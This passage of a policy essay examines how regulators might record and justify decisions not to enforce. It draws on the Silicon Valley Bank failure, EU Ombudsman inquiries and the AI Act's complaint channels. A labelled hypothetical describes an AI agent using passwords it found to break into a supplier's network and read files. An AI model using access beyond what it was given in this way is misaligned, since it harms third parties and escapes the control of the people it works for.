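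Depositors withdrew more than 40 billion dollars on 9 March, and managers expected another 100 billion to go the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. A trigger reached during that run would have left officials with almost no choice but to close the bank.

Other signs had appeared much earlier. Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. When it failed, it had 31 unaddressed supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Yet its supervisors did not lower its overall rating until August 2022, the ABA Banking Journal reports. They were free to act on any of these signs but were slow to. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according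 to beSpacific.

GAO proposed adding triggers that do not depend on capital, as JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports* explains. An AI regulator would also have to choose what to measure. A count of serious incidents, like a bank's reported capital, changes only after much of the damage has happened. Failed security tests and overdue answers to the regulator's questions appear earlier. A company cannot hide overdue answers from the regulator, but officials could keep their number low by asking fewer questions.

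### Reviews after a failure

When a bank's failure causes a material loss to the insurance fund, the inspector general of its federal regulator must find out why. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) examined supervision of the bank from January 2018 to March 2023 and recommended, among other things, guidance telling supervisors to weigh future risks as well as current financial results. The Federal Reserve Board accepted the recommendations.

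The inspector general had found a similar problem twelve years earlier, in a 2011 study of 35 bank failures that the Federal Reserve recounts. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, quotes the study's finding that many examiners identified the main risks but did not force managers to deal with them in time. Since a similar problem appeared again after that study, a review can evidently identify a habit of waiting without ending it.

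Such reviews also examine only the banks that failed. If supervisors were patient with 20 weak banks and 15 recovered, an inspector general would review only the five failures, where patience looked like a mistake. The estimates of what forbearance cost in the savings and loan crisis had the same bias. A fair review of an AI regulator would include some cases in which it did not act and nothing bad happened.

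### Auditors, ombudsmen and legislators

An auditor can find mistakes that no complainant knows about, as New York's Comptroller did by re-examining 32 companies that the city had already checked. The sample can be small. If an agency closes 1,000 complaints without action and an auditor finds no errors in 50 chosen at random, the true error rate is probably below 6 per cent. But an auditor who reviews only closed complaints cannot find breaches that nobody reported.

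The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, including failures to reply or to explain a decision. It cannot give orders, but any EU resident can complain to it without showing the direct and individual concern that the EU courts usually require. The courts had refused to make the Commission pursue complaints against member states, but after an Ombudsman's inquiry in 1997, the Commission agreed to warn complainants before closing their cases and to give its reasons so that they could respond.

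A later inquiry followed a complaint by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that the Commission was not properly checking whether Ireland enforced the GDPR against the large technology companies based there. The Ombudsman recommended closer monitoring, and in 2023 the Commission said it would ask each data protection authority every two months for an overview of its large cross-border investigations. These overviews are confidential, so the public still has to trust the Commission to notice and act on stalled cases.

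The Commission acknowledges in its privacy statement for one complaint channel that AI cases may also reach the Ombudsman, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The Commission keeps the files for ten years after closing a case, so an investigator could examine them. However, the Ombudsman can only make recommendations, and an inquiry can take longer than a model stays on the market.

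Legislators can demand regular reports. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, national authorities tell the Commission each year which banned practices occurred and what action they took. The Commission reports to the Parliament and the Council. But an authority that never looks for banned practices can truthfully report that it found none. A more useful report would also say how many complaints the authority received, how many it closed without action and why it closed each one.

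### What the AI Office owes a complainant

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the relevant authority. The text, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), requires authorities to take complaints into account and handle them under their own procedures. It leaves other legal remedies open but does not itself guarantee complainants reasons or an appeal.

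The AI Office offers little more for the systems it supervises. Under the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, complainants give their names, receive a reference number and hear back if the complaint is outside the Office's remit. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles anyone who writes to an EU institution to an answer, but a short letter saying that the Office has noted the complainant's concerns might be enough.

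The public tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel, open only to companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could not use either channel to complain about the model developer's risk assessment unless it also built AI systems on that model. PPC Land notes that the accused provider may see the file, so a company that can complain may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

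Insiders can report anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which has a secure inbox where they can follow the progress of their report and answer questions. An anonymous employee may therefore learn more about a case than a member of the public who gave their name.

National authorities have the best claim to an explanation. The European Union's July 2026 amendments allowed them to send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into a system it supervises. Within four months, the Office must say that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not. A citizen could ask her national authority to make such a request, but the authority can decline, and the Office sends its reasons to the country's contact point, not to her.

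The same amendments require the AI Office to close an investigation of such a system by formal decision if it has no grounds for finding a breach, and to publish the decision with the names of the parties. The Office must therefore disclose a decision not to enforce, but only in proceedings it has opened, so officials who expect that closing a case would be awkward can avoid doing so by never opening one.

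The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for models, but without a duty to publish. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them. It has no such duty when it asks questions without opening proceedings. If the Commission takes no further action after its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Uuk describes, the regulation does not require it to say so.

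| Person or body | What they learn | Reasons for not acting | A say or an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Reference number, and whether the complaint is outside the remit | Not promised | None in the Act |
| Downstream provider | The same, and whether the complaint is ineligible | Not promised | A hearing before closure, if its complaint led to proceedings |
| Whistleblower | Progress, through the secure inbox | Not promised | None in the Act |
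| National authority | A reply within four months | Yes | None in the Act |
| Company under investigation | The findings against it | Yes, in a decision closing the case | A right to respond, and access to the EU courts |

A draft regulation of October 2026 would add to the procedure under Articles 75c and 75d, which deal with AI systems. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the draft covers accused companies' access to evidence, the protection of business secrets and time limits for fines. None of these provisions entitles a complainant to reasons or an appeal. The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the regulation by the end of the year.

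Under the draft, the Office would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years. These limits keep a company from facing a possible fine indefinitely, but they do not require the Office to make a decision. If a breach had already ended, the Office could restart the clock with one letter in the fourth year, take no further steps, and let its power to fine expire in the ninth without recording a choice not to enforce.

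### A one-page record

A short written record could close much of this gap. Suppose that in March 2027 a customer runs an AI agent built on a model with systemic risk, and the agent breaks into another company's network. The Commission could restrict the model under Article 93, or order urgent interim measures under the implementing regulation before opening proceedings, including keeping the model off the market. It decides to do neither. The details below are invented.

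| Entry | Record of 6 April 2027 |
|---|---|
| Facts found | On 9 March the agent used passwords it found on a customer's system to enter a supplier's network. It read about 400 files and changed none. The provider noticed on 13 March and reported the incident on 15 March. It is not yet known whether the agent copied any files. |
| Rule at issue | Article 55, on reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents without undue delay |
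| Decision | No restriction or recall under Article 93, and no interim measures |
| Reasons | The provider has blocked the route the agent used. The agent did not repeat the intrusion in 200 tests. Three hospitals rely on products built on the model and would need two months to replace it. |
| Lesser steps required | The provider must stop agents from using passwords that users have not given them, hand over its logs by 20 April and pay for 5,000 independent tests by 31 May. The Commission has made these commitments binding. |
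| What would change the decision | A second intrusion, or evidence that the agent copied files |
| Date it lapses | 30 June 2027. The Commission must then open proceedings or give new reasons. |
| Who may contest it | The provider, the customer, the supplier or a national authority, by writing to a reviewer outside the team that decided |

The supplier's engineers could see within minutes that this record relies on too few tests. An agent that behaves well in 200 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1.5 per cent. At 10,000 similar tasks a day, that would mean up to 150 intrusions daily. A clean result in 5,000 tests would lower that limit to about six. The engineers might reasonably ask why the provider can keep selling agents until the tests are finished, and the Commission would have to answer or tighten its terms.

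The record needs to state what happens on the lapse date. When an NRC notice expires, the plant has to obey its licence again. But if a decision not to use Article 93 expires and nobody acts, the model stays on sale as before. The record therefore requires the Commission to take a further step on 30 June.

The last entry goes beyond current law, since the Act gives neither the supplier nor the customer a right to contest such a decision. The Commission could offer an internal review voluntarily, but people would trust the review more if the Commission could not withdraw it when a case became embarrassing.

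### Staff time, candour and rigid triggers

Writing reasons for not enforcing takes time that officials could spend on investigations, and the AI Office has few officials to spare. If it received 300 complaints a year and spent two days explaining each refusal, it would need nearly three full-time officials for the explanations. If it instead wrote full records only for serious incidents and general nonenforcement policies, and produced 20 a year at three days each, the work would take 60 days. For the remaining complaints, officials could choose from a short list of reasons, such as no breach, too little evidence or not enough staff.

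The EU's July amendments also let the AI Office recover its enforcement costs, including staff costs, from companies that break the rules on the AI systems it supervises. This will not pay for explaining why a complaint led to no action, and it does not apply to the rules on models.

Companies may tell a regulator less if they expect the information to be published. When the Commission consulted on its procedure for model cases, CCIA Europe (2026), the European arm of the technology trade association, asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of model security. Security is a serious concern when a file describes how to get round a model's safeguards, but a public record can leave out such details and still state the rule, the decision and the lapse date. The Commission can now compel answers, which should also reduce the loss of candour, although it would still miss information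 it does not know to ask for.

Outsiders may have more to lose from disclosure than companies do. Under the implementing regulation, a researcher who voluntarily sends the Commission evidence about a model agrees that the accused provider may get access to it. The Future of Life Institute asks for stronger protection for such people in its comments on the October draft, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Leaving their names out of any published record would help, but in a small field the evidence itself might identify them.

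A threshold that forces a ban will sometimes force an unwarranted one, and a more sensitive threshold will do so more often. Suppose two of 30 providers are heading for a serious incident. A late trigger might catch only one of them, while an earlier trigger might catch both but also flag six harmless providers. If the trigger requires a recall, the regulator would remove six products unnecessarily, but if it requires a written decision within 30 days, the regulator would only have to write six extra short documents. Congress took a middle course with banks by requiring closure but allowing documented exceptions.

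### Whether publication makes permission clearer

The strongest objection to publishing decisions not to enforce is that every firm learns what it can get away with. If the regulator stays silent, competitors at least can't be sure whether it noticed the breach. The history of e-cigarettes supports the objection, since manufacturers relied for years on the FDA's published policy.

The effect depends on what the regulator publishes. In the earlier example, the firm sees an even chance that its regulator is willing to ban anything. A ban would cost the firm 100, a breach would earn it 10, and a willing regulator bans in 40 per cent of cases. Suppose a willing regulator publishes demanding conditions in another 40 per cent of cases and stays silent in the remaining 20 per cent, while an unwilling one publishes such conditions in 20 per cent and stays silent in 80 per cent.

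If a rival breaks the rule and the regulator publishes conditions, the firm's estimate of the chance that the regulator is willing to enforce rises to 67 per cent, and its expected penalty rises from 20 to about 27. If the regulator stays silent, the estimate falls to 20 per cent and the expected penalty to 8, so the firm breaks the rule. Publishing conditions deters more than silence in this example because unwilling regulators seldom impose them. If unwilling regulators imposed them as often as willing ones, the expected penalty would stay at 20. Announcing only that the regulator will take no action does not have this benefit.

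Secrecy also treats firms unequally. If the regulator privately decides to tolerate one company's violation, that company knows not to expect enforcement, while a more cautious rival may spend heavily to obey the same rule. A published record at least gives both the same information.

A regulator can reduce the damage from disclosing a decision not to enforce by publishing its reasons later. The Federal Reserve released more than two dozen confidential documents about Silicon Valley Bank seven weeks after the bank failed. If officials know that their reasons will become public in a year, they have some incentive to write good ones, and by then firms can no longer rely on the decision. But people harmed in the meantime cannot contest a decision they do not know about.

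If an agency delays publishing its record of a decision not to enforce, somebody outside the agency should see the record immediately. An ombudsman or inspector general could review it in confidence and ask for a new decision if the agency's reasons were poor. The people affected by an incident could also see a version without trade secrets. However, a confidential reviewer might become too close to the agency, and outsiders would have trouble noticing until the records were published.

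Expiry dates limit how long firms can treat a decision not to enforce as permission, but only if renewal is difficult. President Trump's pause of the TikTok ban had an expiry date, but he kept extending it. A second renewal could require a more senior official's signature, new evidence and immediate publication.

Decisions about a single incident should probably be reviewed confidentially at once and published when they lapse. A general nonenforcement policy should be public from the start. The firms it covers must know about it to use it, so secrecy would mainly hide it from the people the unenforced rule protects.
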